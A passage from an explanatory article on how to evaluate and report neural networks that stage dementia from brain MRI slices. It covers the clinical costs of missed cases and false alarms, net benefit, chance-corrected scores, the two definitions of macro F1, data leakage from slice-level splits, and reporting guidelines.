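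Some doctors think the benefit is too small to matter. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* points out that 2.92 points is below the trial's own thresholds for a meaningful change, which are 5 points for mild cognitive impairment and 9 for mild dementia. This is a fair warning, but the comparison is imperfect because such thresholds are usually meant for the change in one person, while 2.92 is a difference between two group averages. Some patients will have gained more than the average and others nothing. In the lecanemab trial, people with two copies of ApoE4 showed no benefit on the CDR-SB.

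A missed patient's loss also depends on how long the mistake lasts. If the benefit builds up steadily, starting lecanemab a year late reduces it by about 0.3 points on the 18-point scale. A patient missed at the very mild stage may well still qualify for the drug a year or two later, but one missed at the mild stage has less time before the disease becomes moderate and they no longer qualify. Missing a mild case is therefore probably worse for the individual, although networks miss far more very mild cases. In ADD-Net+, 60 of the 62 missed slices were very mild.

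### What a false alarm costs

A person without dementia who gets a dementia label faces weeks of worry, a specialist appointment and memory tests. The process usually ends there, but if the results are borderline, the next step may be a test for amyloid. For lecanemab, that means a PET scan or a sample of spinal fluid, according to slides from NICE.

The worst outcome is treatment for a disease the person doesn't have. The amyloid test prevents most such cases, but some older people with normal memory also have amyloid plaques. Both drugs can cause ARIA, swelling or bleeding in the brain that shows up on MRI. According to EMA, more than one patient in ten on either drug has small bleeds. Most people with ARIA notice nothing, but FDA warns that it can be fatal. Lilly changed donanemab's dosing schedule to reduce the swelling, as it announced in *FDA approves updated label for Lilly's Kisunla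 (donanemab-azbt) with new dosing* (2025).

Treatment also uses up money and scanner time. FDA asks for an MRI before lecanemab and four more in the first six months. At the list prices on NICE's slides, a person weighing 70 kg would need £820 of lecanemab every two weeks, or about £21,300 a year, before the cost of scans and nursing. (The NHS would pay less, since Eisai has offered a discount.)

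Further checks can correct a false alarm at each of these steps. A false all-clear gets no such check unless the patient comes back.

### When mild dementia gets the label moderate

Under-staging is the more common error in these networks, but over-staging also matters when a drug is restricted to earlier stages of the disease. A patient with mild dementia who is labeled moderate would be refused a drug they qualify for. In the EU, doctors must also stop lecanemab once a patient reaches moderate disease, so a wrong label at a follow-up visit could end treatment early.

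In the published tests, networks rarely labelled very mild or mild cases as moderate. ADD-Net+ made this error on none of its 134 mild slices, and VGG16 on none of its 150. Islam and Zhang's ensemble made it for one of 13 people with very mild or mild dementia. These low counts are not very reassuring, because a network can recognise the two brains that almost certainly supplied all the moderate slices without learning to tell mild dementia from moderate.

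### Putting misses and false alarms on one scale

Cost-weighted error gives each kind of mistake its own price. If $c_{kj}$ is the cost of labelling a case of stage $k$ as stage $j$, and correct answers cost nothing, the average cost per case is

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_j c_{kj}\,C_{kj}$$

If every error has a weight of 1, this measure equals the ordinary error rate, or 1 minus accuracy. Accuracy therefore gives equal weight to missing a patient and calling in a healthy person. The two invented classifiers with 91.5% accuracy tie only under that assumption. If a miss is even slightly worse than a false alarm, the classifier that found every very mild case is better.

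The difficulty is choosing the prices. Net benefit gets at them through a question doctors find easier: how likely must dementia be before you would refer this patient? Call that probability the threshold, $p_t$. A doctor with a threshold of 10% will accept nine unnecessary referrals to find one patient, so a false alarm is worth one ninth of a found case. That ratio, $p_t/(1-p_t)$, is the threshold odds, and

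$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Net benefit ranks tests in the same order as cost-weighted error does when a miss costs $(1-p_t)/p_t$ times as much as a false alarm.

Collapse the four stages of ADD-Net+ into dementia and no dementia. It detected 418 of 480 dementia slices and raised 27 false alarms among the other 480. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is

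$$\frac{418}{960} - \frac{27}{960}\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.432$$

A clinic could also ignore the network and refer everyone. It would then find all 480 and call in 480 people for nothing:

$$\frac{480}{960} - \frac{480}{960}\times\frac{1}{9} = 0.444$$

Referring everyone scores higher. The network spares 453 people a pointless referral, which at one ninth each is worth about 50 found cases, but it misses 62. With other thresholds the result changes:

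| Threshold | Unnecessary referrals accepted per case found | Net benefit, ADD-Net+ | Net benefit, refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.434 | 0.474 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.432 | 0.444 |
| 12% | 7.3 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.428 | 0.375 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.407 | 0.000 |

The order reverses at 12.0% because that is the share of slices cleared by the network that showed dementia (62 of 515). A doctor who would refer anyone with a 12% chance of dementia should also refer the people the network clears, so the network's answer doesn't affect whom the doctor should refer.

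The right threshold depends on the next step. A threshold of 10% or less seems reasonable for an interview and some memory tests, which do little harm. It should be higher for a spinal tap and much higher for an antibody infusion.

### Three reasons to distrust the 12%

The calculation treats 960 slices as 960 patients, but the slices come from at most 200 people, nearly all of whom were probably also in the training data. The network would do worse on new people. If half the people in a new group had dementia, and the network detected 67% of them and cleared 67% of the others, a third of the people it cleared would have dementia. Those rates are in line with the accuracy that Yagis and colleagues found on new people from OASIS-1.

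Half of the slices show dementia, which is far from the share in most places where doctors might use such a tool. *ADD-Net+* describes the mix as genuine clinical prevalence, consistent with screening populations. That is wrong for screening, since only about 15% of Americans aged 65 or over are at one of the three dementia stages that the network can label. The next table reweights the network's results to the memory clinic and the US population from the previous section. The last two columns give the share of cleared people who have dementia, which is also the threshold above which the network beats referring everyone:

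| Setting | Share with dementia, including very mild | Missed per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Dementia among those cleared | The same, with 67% of each group labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 50% | 65 | 28 | 12% | 33% |
| Memory clinic | 91% | 102 | 5 | 55% | 83% |
| US, 65 or over | 15% | 12 | 48 | 1.4% | 8% |

A negative result from the network is nearly useless in a memory clinic, because more than half of the people who received one would have dementia, even assuming the network's flattering test results. It looks much more reliable in the general population, partly because most people there don't have dementia.

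The third problem is that the calculation uses only one operating point, at which the network gives each slice its most probable label. A doctor with a low threshold for referral would want a network set to flag more people. At a 10% threshold, ADD-Net+ would have a higher net benefit than referring everyone if a lower cut-off caught 14 of its 62 missed slices while adding 20 false alarms. It ranks the test slices well enough to make that likely, though it may rank them well because it saw the same brains in training. A full analysis would plot net benefit for every threshold, which requires the network's probabilities as well as its labels.

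### Nobody stages dementia from one slice

A neurologist could object that no clinician assigns a CDR score from a single MRI slice, so a network that misreads the slice harms nobody.

The objection is right about how doctors work. They stage the disease from an interview rather than a scan. Diagnosis usually starts with an interview too, along with a memory test and blood tests for other causes of confusion, such as thyroid disease or low vitamin B12. MRI has a supporting role. It can show a tumour, a stroke or a build-up of fluid, and a shrunken hippocampus makes Alzheimer's disease more likely. But a normal scan does not rule out early Alzheimer's disease, so it should never be used as an all-clear.

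Amyloid PET and spinal fluid tests show whether a patient has the protein deposits of Alzheimer's disease. Blood tests, especially for a form of tau called P-tau217, increasingly help doctors decide who needs those more demanding tests. *Donanemab treatment effect by baseline tau burden and disease severity* used P-tau217 to divide 1,636 trial participants into thirds. None of these tests gives a CDR stage, since two people with the same amount of amyloid can differ greatly in how well they manage at home.

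Even when prescribing the drugs, doctors use MRI mainly as a safety check. The EMA bars both antibodies for anyone whose scan shows more than four microbleeds (tiny old bleeds in the brain) or certain other signs of bleeding or swelling. The Kaggle images could not be used for this check because they are T1-weighted, a type of image on which microbleeds are hard to see, and include only a few slices per brain.

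Commercial products such as NeuroQuant and icobrain also leave the diagnosis to the doctor. They measure the volume of the hippocampus and other brain structures and compare it with that of healthy people of the same age. No widely used product is known to assign a CDR stage from an MRI scan.

The objection holds only if software is always used alongside a full assessment, and researchers have proposed a larger role for it. Islam and Zhang recommended their ensemble for early-stage diagnosis, and *ADD-Net+* proposes that clinicians review the predictions in which the network has low confidence. Under that arrangement, nobody would review a wrong all-clear if the network was confident in it.

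### Actual and conditional harm

These networks have caused almost no harm so far, because they labelled stored research images and no patient's care depended on the results.

The harm from a missed case depends on how a hospital uses the software. If a doctor has already interviewed the patient and a relative, the doctor can overrule a wrong label, although a busy one might defer to it. The published error rates would do serious harm if the software decided which referred patients get an appointment. Each miss might then delay a diagnosis by months or years, and the people most affected would be those with very mild dementia, whom the networks miss most.

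Missed cases would do little harm if a program searched for signs of dementia in the scans that hospitals already take of older people after falls or headaches. Most early cases go undiagnosed now, so a patient the program missed would usually be no worse off than before, provided that nobody told them the scan was clear. The main harm would then come from false alarms, and a realistic error rate would produce many of them. Among 1,000 Americans aged 65 or over, a program that was correct for 67% of each group would flag about 100 people correctly and 280 wrongly.

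## Reporting that shows a missed stage

The harm from a missed case depends on which wrong label the patient received, and many published results leave that out. Islam and Zhang gave recall, precision and support for every stage, which shows that their ensemble recognised two of six very mild cases but not how it labelled the other four. Four arrangements of the labels are possible, and in them the ensemble labelled none, one or two of the missed cases non-demented. A confusion matrix would have shown which labels they received, and for four stages it takes only 16 whole numbers.

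### The matrix, in counts

Researchers should report the counts themselves, because percentages don't show how few patients they are based on. A recall of 50% for moderate dementia means much less if it was one case of two. With the counts, a reader can calculate every measure that depends only on the true and predicted labels, including ones the researchers didn't choose. The reader can also adjust the results for another population or weight each kind of mistake by its seriousness.

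Two results remain unclear without a confusion matrix. Sifat and colleagues' four-stage network was probably no more accurate than labelling everyone non-demented would have been, and a matrix would show how many of the roughly 11 patients it staged correctly. A matrix would also show which of Deenadayalan and colleagues' two conflicting figures for average recall on OASIS scans is right.

Counts also help readers catch mistakes. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported mean is possible for the stated sample size. The test also works for recall, which is a mean of zeros and ones, and it shows that one of Islam and Zhang's tables reports an impossible recall of 0.60 for seven mild cases.

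### Patients, baselines and named averages

A table of recall for each stage should include a support column that counts people as well as images. The model in Deenadayalan and colleagues' main run identified all nine moderate slices, ADD-Net+ identified all ten, and VGG16 in Zuniga and colleagues' benchmark identified all 150. All of these slices probably show the same two people. If "2 people" were printed beside the 150, few readers would take the result as evidence about moderate dementia in general. Researchers who use the Kaggle files can't count the people in a test set, but they can say so and give the number of people in the whole collection.

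The number of people at each stage also shows when a stage is too small to measure. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) cites early advice that a test should include at least 100 to 200 people from the smaller outcome group. OASIS-1 has 100 people with dementia across all stages, so no test on it can meet that standard for any single dementia stage.

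Reporting the majority-class baseline takes one line. If Islam and Zhang had reported theirs (83%), readers would have seen that one of the three networks in the ensemble, and both of the larger ensembles, did worse than a rule that ignores the scan. Reporting the baseline would also have changed how readers see Sifat and colleagues' 79.25% and Deenadayalan and colleagues' three reruns.

A paper should specify the type of each average it reports. If Islam and Zhang had written "weighted-average recall 93%, macro-average recall 67%", readers would have been less likely to mistake the 93% for the share of patients the model detected.

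### Intervals, repeated runs and the population

Confidence intervals should come from resampling people. *Prospective clinical indication, post-hoc report leakage, and fusion design* (2026), a study of chest X-rays, did this with a test set of 1,136 patients. For each of 2,000 replicates, it drew 1,136 patients at random with replacement, included every selected X-ray study from each one, and recalculated the scores. *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* uses the same method for dementia, also with 2,000 replicates, and its reporting is a good example in other ways too. It gives each person one prediction, from a network that had not trained on that person, and reports precision, recall and F1 for each class with confusion matrices. It also separates mild confusions, such as labelling someone with mild cognitive impairment as normal, from severe ones between normal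 cognition and Alzheimer's disease.

Resampling people would have widened Deenadayalan and colleagues' interval for balanced accuracy, but it cannot make up for a stage having only two cases. Islam and Zhang's test set has 88 cases, two of them moderate. If those 88 cases were resampled, about 13% of the replicates would contain no moderate case, and recall for that stage would be undefined. The chest X-ray team discarded replicates with a similar gap. Researchers who do this should report how many they discarded.

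Three further practices would each have exposed a different failure:

- **Several seeds.** Only the reruns revealed that Deenadayalan and colleagues' 95.9% was not repeatable. The number of moderate slices found varied even more, so researchers should give recall for each run as well as accuracy.
- **A subject-level split.** Sifat and colleagues' accuracy fell from 99.19% to 79.25% when they divided people instead of slices.
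- **The intended population's class mix.** VGG16's precision for very mild dementia was 0.90 on equal numbers of each stage, but would be about 0.42 among Americans aged 65 or over.

### Scores that correct for chance

Many researchers add a score that allows for the correct answers a network would get by chance. The two most common are the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and Cohen's kappa. *Performance metrics in machine learning* credits Gorodkin with extending MCC from two classes to any number. Let $c$ be the number of correct labels, $N$ the number of cases, $n_k$ the number of cases truly at stage $k$ and $m_k$ the number that received label $k$. Then

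$$\text{MCC} = \frac{cN - \sum_k n_k m_k}{\sqrt{\left(N^2 - \sum_k n_k^2\right)\left(N^2 - \sum_k m_k^2\right)}} \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{cN - \sum_k n_k m_k}{N^2 - \sum_k n_k m_k}$$

The sum $\sum_k n_k m_k$ divided by $N^2$ is the agreement expected by chance. It is the accuracy of a network that gives out the same number of each label but to randomly chosen people. For Islam and Zhang's ensemble, the true totals are 73, 6, 7 and 2, and the label totals are 75, 2, 9 and 2. Chance agreement is 5,554/7,744, or 71.7%, almost all of it from people who are non-demented and get that label. The scores are

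$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1{,}662}{\sqrt{2{,}326 \times 2{,}030}} = 0.765 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{1{,}662}{2{,}190} = 0.759$$

Kappa and MCC have the same numerator, and their denominators are equal only if the network uses each label exactly as often as the stage occurs. Otherwise kappa's denominator is larger, so kappa is closer to zero than MCC. The ensemble gave the very mild label to two people instead of six and the mild label to nine instead of seven, which produced the small gap. A wide gap suggests that a network underuses a label. On a test set with the OASIS set's proportions, a network that labelled every very mild slice non-demented and every other slice correctly would have an MCC of 0.52 and a kappa of 0.41.

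Both scores for the ensemble fall between its accuracy of 0.93 and its balanced accuracy of 0.67. The correction for chance removes most of the credit for labelling healthy people correctly, but each case still counts once, so the six very mild cases carry little weight. In balanced accuracy, those six together count as much as the 73 healthy people.

Neither MCC nor kappa takes account of how far apart two stages are. Quadratic-weighted kappa does. Number the stages from 0 to 3 and charge each error the square of the distance between the true stage and the label:

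$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k,j} (k-j)^2\, C_{kj}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k,j} (k-j)^2\, n_k m_j}$$

Here $C_{kj}$ is again the number of cases at stage $k$ with label $j$. Labelling a moderate case non-demented is weighted nine times as heavily as labelling it mild. The ensemble's weighted kappa is 0.94 if arrangement A of the errors is correct, 0.87 for B, 0.85 for C and 0.78 for D. Someone who has only the per-class table therefore can't tell whether it is excellent or only fair.

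### How each summary can mislead

Weighted kappa has a serious weakness for early dementia. It gives its smallest penalty both to calling a very mild case non-demented and to calling it mild, because each is one stage off. But the first error may end the patient's work-up, while the second hardly affects treatment. The network just described, which never recognised very mild dementia on the OASIS mix, would have a weighted kappa of 0.75.

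MCC and ordinary kappa can stay high when a network misses a rare stage completely. On a test set with the Kaggle set's proportions, a network that labelled every moderate slice mild and got everything else right would score 0.98 on both.

Balanced accuracy has the opposite problem, since it gives a tiny class too much influence. Deenadayalan and colleagues' test set has nine moderate slices and 336 very mild ones, so a network could miss 37 more very mild slices than another, find one more moderate slice, and have about the same balanced accuracy. Macro F1 is less sensitive to the tiny class, but still too sensitive. If the main run had labelled one of the nine moderate slices as mild, macro F1 would have fallen by about 1.6 points and overall accuracy by 0.1.

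Macro F1 also has two definitions. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages":

$$\text{Averaged F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k} \qquad\qquad \text{F1 of averages} = \frac{2\bar P\bar R}{\bar P+\bar R}$$

where $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ are the macro averages of precision and recall. The F1 of averages is never lower. The formulas agree when precision equals recall in every class, and differ most when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse. In one of Opitz and Burst's examples, a two-class classifier labels only 200 of 10,200 cases correctly. Its averaged F1 is 0.02 and its F1 of averages is 0.50. They proved that the gap can approach 0.5 and showed that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently.

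Islam and Zhang's ensemble has such a pattern, with precision 1.00 and recall 0.33 for very mild dementia, and precision 0.67 and recall 0.86 for mild:

| Network | Averaged F1 | F1 of averages |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.663 | 0.674 |
| Ensemble | 0.684 | 0.724 |
| Ensemble's lead | 0.021 | 0.050 |

The ensemble's lead more than doubles when the same predictions are scored with the F1 of averages. The extra lead comes mainly from the ensemble's perfect precision for very mild dementia, a stage it mostly missed.

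Opitz and Burst recommend the averaged F1 and ask researchers to at least name the formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* finds that the F1 of averages has one advantage, a chance level fixed at 1 divided by the number of classes, but is harder to interpret. The averaged F1 is better for detecting a missed stage because a low F1 for one stage always lowers it, whereas in the F1 of averages, high precision for other stages can offset that stage's low recall.

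A stage's AUC can be perfect even when its recall is zero. Suppose a network gives each of nine moderate slices a probability of 0.45 for mild and 0.40 for moderate, and gives every other slice at most 0.20 for moderate. The AUC for moderate is 1.00 because all nine slices rank above the rest, but the network labels all nine mild. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about a cancer model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but doctors would then advise even women at very high risk against advanced surgery.

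### The dispute over F1 and balanced measures

Van Calster and colleagues go further and argue that researchers shouldn't use most of these scores to judge medical models. Their journal review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), covers 32 measures for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They judge each measure by two standards. It should be proper, meaning that on average no wrong set of probabilities can score better than the correct one. It should also either describe statistical performance or weigh the consequences of errors correctly, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures meet both standards, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither.

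Accuracy fails the first standard when, for example, 100 patients each have a 20% chance of dementia and a doctor refers anyone with at least a 10% chance. With a model that gives the correct probabilities, the doctor refers all 100 patients, 20 of whom have dementia, so the accuracy is 20%. With a model that wrongly gives everyone a 5% chance, the doctor refers nobody and misses all 20 patients with dementia, yet the accuracy is 80%. The net benefit is 0.11 for the correct model and 0 for the wrong one.

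Balanced accuracy has a different flaw. Labelling someone who has probability $p$ of dementia as demented raises expected sensitivity in proportion to $p/s$, where $s$ is the share of people with dementia, and lowers expected specificity in proportion to $(1-p)/(1-s)$. The label therefore improves balanced accuracy only if $p$ is greater than $s$. In the Barcelona memory clinic, 91% of patients had at least very mild dementia, so a network tuned for balanced accuracy there would label a patient with an 85% chance of dementia as not demented, which doctors would not want.

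F1 does not count healthy people whom the network correctly clears. If someone labelled every patient in that clinic demented, the F1 for dementia would be 0.95. ADD-Net+'s F1, reweighted to the same mix of patients, would be 0.94. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes the same weakness in tests of language models that look for errors in clinical text, where a model can reach an F1 of about 0.68 by always giving the same answer.

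Van Calster and colleagues also examined a real model, ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women whose data were not used to build it, there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. After the researchers corrected these underestimates, every strictly proper measure improved. At the 10% threshold, sensitivity also improved, but accuracy, F1, balanced accuracy and MCC got markedly worse, so choosing by F1 would have favoured the uncorrected version.

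They instead recommend the AUC, a plot comparing predicted with observed risks, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the probabilities for each outcome group. The last plot would show whether ADD-Net+ was narrowly wrong or far off on the 60 very mild slices it labelled non-demented.

Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, conclude that the AUC alone is not enough when one outcome is rare, and ask for routine reporting of measures that take the classes into account. Van Calster and colleagues don't recommend the AUC alone either, but researchers disagree about what to report with it. Chicco and Jurman, cited in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, prefer MCC to both accuracy and F1 for two-class problems, while Van Calster and colleagues class MCC as improper and find its value hard to interpret.

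Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, also focus on consequences but reach a different recommendation. They argue that the AUC suits decisions with a limited number of places when that number varies or isn't known in advance, as when a clinic's available appointments change from month to month. When doctors can decide about each patient separately but don't agree on an exact threshold, they recommend averaging the weighted errors over the plausible thresholds. At threshold $t$, each false alarm has weight $t$ and each miss has weight $1-t$.

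This is useful for ADD-Net+, because the better choice between using the network and referring everyone changes at a threshold of 12%. With the network's labels held fixed, the average cost over thresholds from 5% to 20% is 0.060 per slice for the network and 0.063 for referring everyone. The network is therefore barely worth using over that range, even on test slices that probably come from brains in its training set.

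The case against using F1 and balanced accuracy to guide medical decisions is strong. It applies less directly to a four-stage label, because Van Calster and colleagues analyze only yes-or-no outcomes, although they expect many of the principles to carry over. Researchers can address this by stating each decision as a yes-or-no question. For referral, the question is whether the patient has any dementia. For the anti-amyloid drugs, it is whether the patient is at the very mild or mild stage. The four recommended items apply to both questions.

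Papers should still report recall for each stage, because it is the clearest evidence that a network misses one. Van Calster and colleagues accept sensitivity (another name for recall) and specificity as additional descriptive measures, but they reject any single score that combines different errors without specified weights for how bad each one is.

### What the guidelines ask for

Four sets of guidance cover most of these practices:

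| Guidance | Field | Advice that bears on a missed stage |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics Reloaded | Medical image analysis | Choose measures from the features of the problem, such as class imbalance and unequal costs |
| CLAIM 2024 | AI in medical imaging | State whether the training and test sets separate images, patients or hospitals; give uncertainty estimates; analyse the errors |
| TRIPOD+AI | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | Explain any method used for class imbalance; give performance with confidence intervals |
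| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy studies of AI | Builds on STARD 2015, which includes a cross-table of test results against the true diagnosis and the spread of disease severity |

More than 70 experts developed the framework in *Metrics reloaded* (2022), which has no single best measure. Researchers using it describe their problem before choosing a measure. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) gives a language model a simplified version of these rules, with AUC as the default and average precision for highly imbalanced classes. Van Calster and colleagues object to switching to average precision for imbalanced classes because it depends on how common the disease is and leaves out patients correctly identified as not having it.

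TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist that replaces one from 2015, which Boulesteix, Denniston and colleagues say researchers should no longer use. It applies to any prediction model, with or without machine learning.

STARD's cross-table is a confusion matrix. If Islam and Zhang had reported one, their readers wouldn't have had to reconstruct the errors.

However, a study can follow reporting guidelines and still use a slice-level split, as long as it describes the split. Deenadayalan and colleagues did describe theirs, so readers can discount the 95.94% but still don't know how the network would perform on new patients.

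### What published papers report

Deenadayalan and colleagues also tabulated earlier work, including nine four-stage studies that all divided their data by slice. They found no description of any control for leakage in the nine studies, and for five they could not determine how class imbalance had been handled. The table is a selection of representative studies, so these problems may be less common across the whole field. Its results do agree with the review by Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues, which found clear or possible leakage in half of 32 studies, and with the 2026 review, in which few of the studies using convolutional networks reported a split by person.

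Awang, Ali and Faheem (2025), in *Recent Advancements in Neuroimaging‐Based Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Using Deep Learning Approaches*, selected 218 publications for a review of work from 2021 to 2025. They complain that studies use different performance criteria with no common benchmark. Their own table of unsupervised models also makes comparison hard, because it lists each study's data, image type and key finding but not the class sizes or the kind of split. Some findings are just "high accuracy" or "good classification accuracy". Another gives the accuracy of four classification tasks as 7.68%, which is far worse than guessing and is presumably an improvement that the reviewers mistook for a score.

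None of these counts shows how many Alzheimer's papers report recall for each stage or a confidence interval. The nearest figures are for machine learning in general. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. For two-class models, accuracy was the most common measure at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability, with a share above 50% at both. AUC was the most common at CHIL, a health conference. The language model may have misread some papers, but accuracy's lead outside health research is probably too large to be explained by such errors.

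### A results table in the recommended form

The tables below present Deenadayalan and colleagues' main run in the form a reader needs. The intervals treat slices as independent, so they are too narrow. The number of people is for the whole Kaggle set and comes from *XDementNET*. The last column reweights the results to the stage mix of the Barcelona memory clinic.

| True stage | Labelled non-demented | Labelled very mild | Labelled mild | Labelled moderate | Test slices | People in whole set | Recall (95% interval) | Precision, test set | Precision, memory clinic |
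|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 476 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 480 | 100 | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Very mild | 23 | 311 | 2 | 0 | 336 | 70 | 0.93 (0.89–0.95) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 125 | 0 | 135 | 28 | 0.93 (0.87–0.96) | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1.00 (0.66–1.00) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A complete report would add the AUC, the plot of predicted against observed risks and the net benefit for each decision, all of which require the network's probabilities. The remaining entries fit in a short list:

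| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with majority-class baseline | 95.9%, against 50.0% |
| The same at the memory clinic's mix | 93.9%, against 55.1% |
| Balanced accuracy (macro-average recall) | 96.1% |
| Macro F1 (mean of the four F1 scores) | 0.968 |
| MCC, kappa, quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.93, 0.93, 0.94 |
| Under-staging | 33 of 39 errors |
| Accuracy in three reruns | 52.1%, 29.0%, 53.0% |
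| Moderate slices found in the reruns | 0, 7 and 0 of 9 |
| Split | By slice; 91% of test slices closely match a training slice |
| Intervals resampled by patient | Impossible without patient identifiers |
| Recall for each stage in new patients | Not measured |
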